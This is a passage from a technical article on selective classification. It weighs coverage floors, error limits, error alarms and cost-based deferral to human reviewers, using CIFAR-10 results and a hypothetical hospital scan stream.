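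The CIFAR-10 lead over softmax may be partly due to an unusually weak baseline. By Chow's slope relation, mistakes should be most common among the images a classifier is least confident about. But the softmax system misclassified only about 18% of its least confident 4.8% of images, compared with 47% of the next 4.7%. Gangrade and colleagues call the shape of the resulting error-coverage curve "curious". In Geifman and El-Yaniv's softmax results with a different network, the two figures were in the expected order, at about 49% and 34%.

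Much of one-sided prediction's lead over Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 comes from its higher accuracy at full coverage. It led by 1.07 points when both methods answered everything and by 1.47 points at 90% coverage, so better abstention can account for only about 0.4 points of the lead.

### A bad day under a coverage floor

The main objection to fixing coverage is that it forces the system to answer when it should decline. Suppose a fault makes half of a hospital's scans unreadable. Under a 92% coverage floor, the system may decline only 8% of all scans, so unreadable scans that it must still answer make up at least 42% of the total. An error limit would require the system to abstain, although the operator would need labels, or a confidence score that reflected the fault, to enforce it.

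One remedy is to add an error alarm. In the four-group stream, reviewers with capacity for 1,680 cases could use 300 of those reviews to check a random sample of the system's answers. An alarm that sounded at nine or more mistakes would go off on about 2% of ordinary days and 90% of days like the bad one. These checks would leave fewer reviews for declined cases, so coverage would have to rise to 86.2%, which adds about 15 wrong answers on an ordinary day.

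A fixed reject rate can't reveal trouble, but the operator can still look for it without labels by counting how many inputs fall below the usual confidence threshold. On the bad day, that share rises from 16.8% to 30.2%. Like any check based on confidence, this count will miss mistakes that the system makes confidently.

The operator can also set both limits and decide beforehand which one to relax if they conflict, so that whoever is on duty doesn't have to choose under pressure. A raw limit of 1% and a coverage floor of 83.2% can both be met on the ordinary day but not on the bad one. On the bad day, keeping the error limit would take 1,960 extra reviews and prevent 178 wrong answers, or about one for every 11 reviews. A hospital might keep the error limit and call in more staff, or let the less urgent cases wait. A service that must answer every request immediately might keep the coverage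 floor and warn users that its answers are less reliable than usual. Either could switch the system off if the error passed a higher limit.

Setting a penalty for each rejection avoids a hard limit on either coverage or error. If r(x) is known, keeping the threshold at 5% is equivalent to using Chow's fixed penalty, with a rejection counting one twentieth as much as a wrong answer. Both the workload and the errors then rise on the bad day, as in the last row of the first table. But a small change in the penalty can greatly change the workload. On the ordinary stream, the system declines 30% of cases at a penalty of 4.9% but only 10% at 5.1%. Pietraszek noticed the same sensitivity in simulations and proposed the bounded models for cases where the penalties would be guesses.

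Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the price depend on the reviewers' backlog. Their system defers a question to an expert when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of one more review, including the delay it causes. In terms of local error, the rule is to defer when

r(x) > (cost of one more review) / (cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1,000, a review costs 10, and each case in the queue costs 0.1 per minute. If the experts finish a case every two minutes on average, a new case behind b others waits about 2(b + 1) minutes. Ignoring later arrivals, one more review costs 10.2 when the queue is empty and 30.2 when 100 cases are waiting, so the threshold on local error rises from about 1% to 3%.

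In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could clear every question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. In the model, experts are assumed to be always right, which favours deferral. The queue also has a maximum length, and once it is full, the system has to answer every new question, however uncertain the answer.
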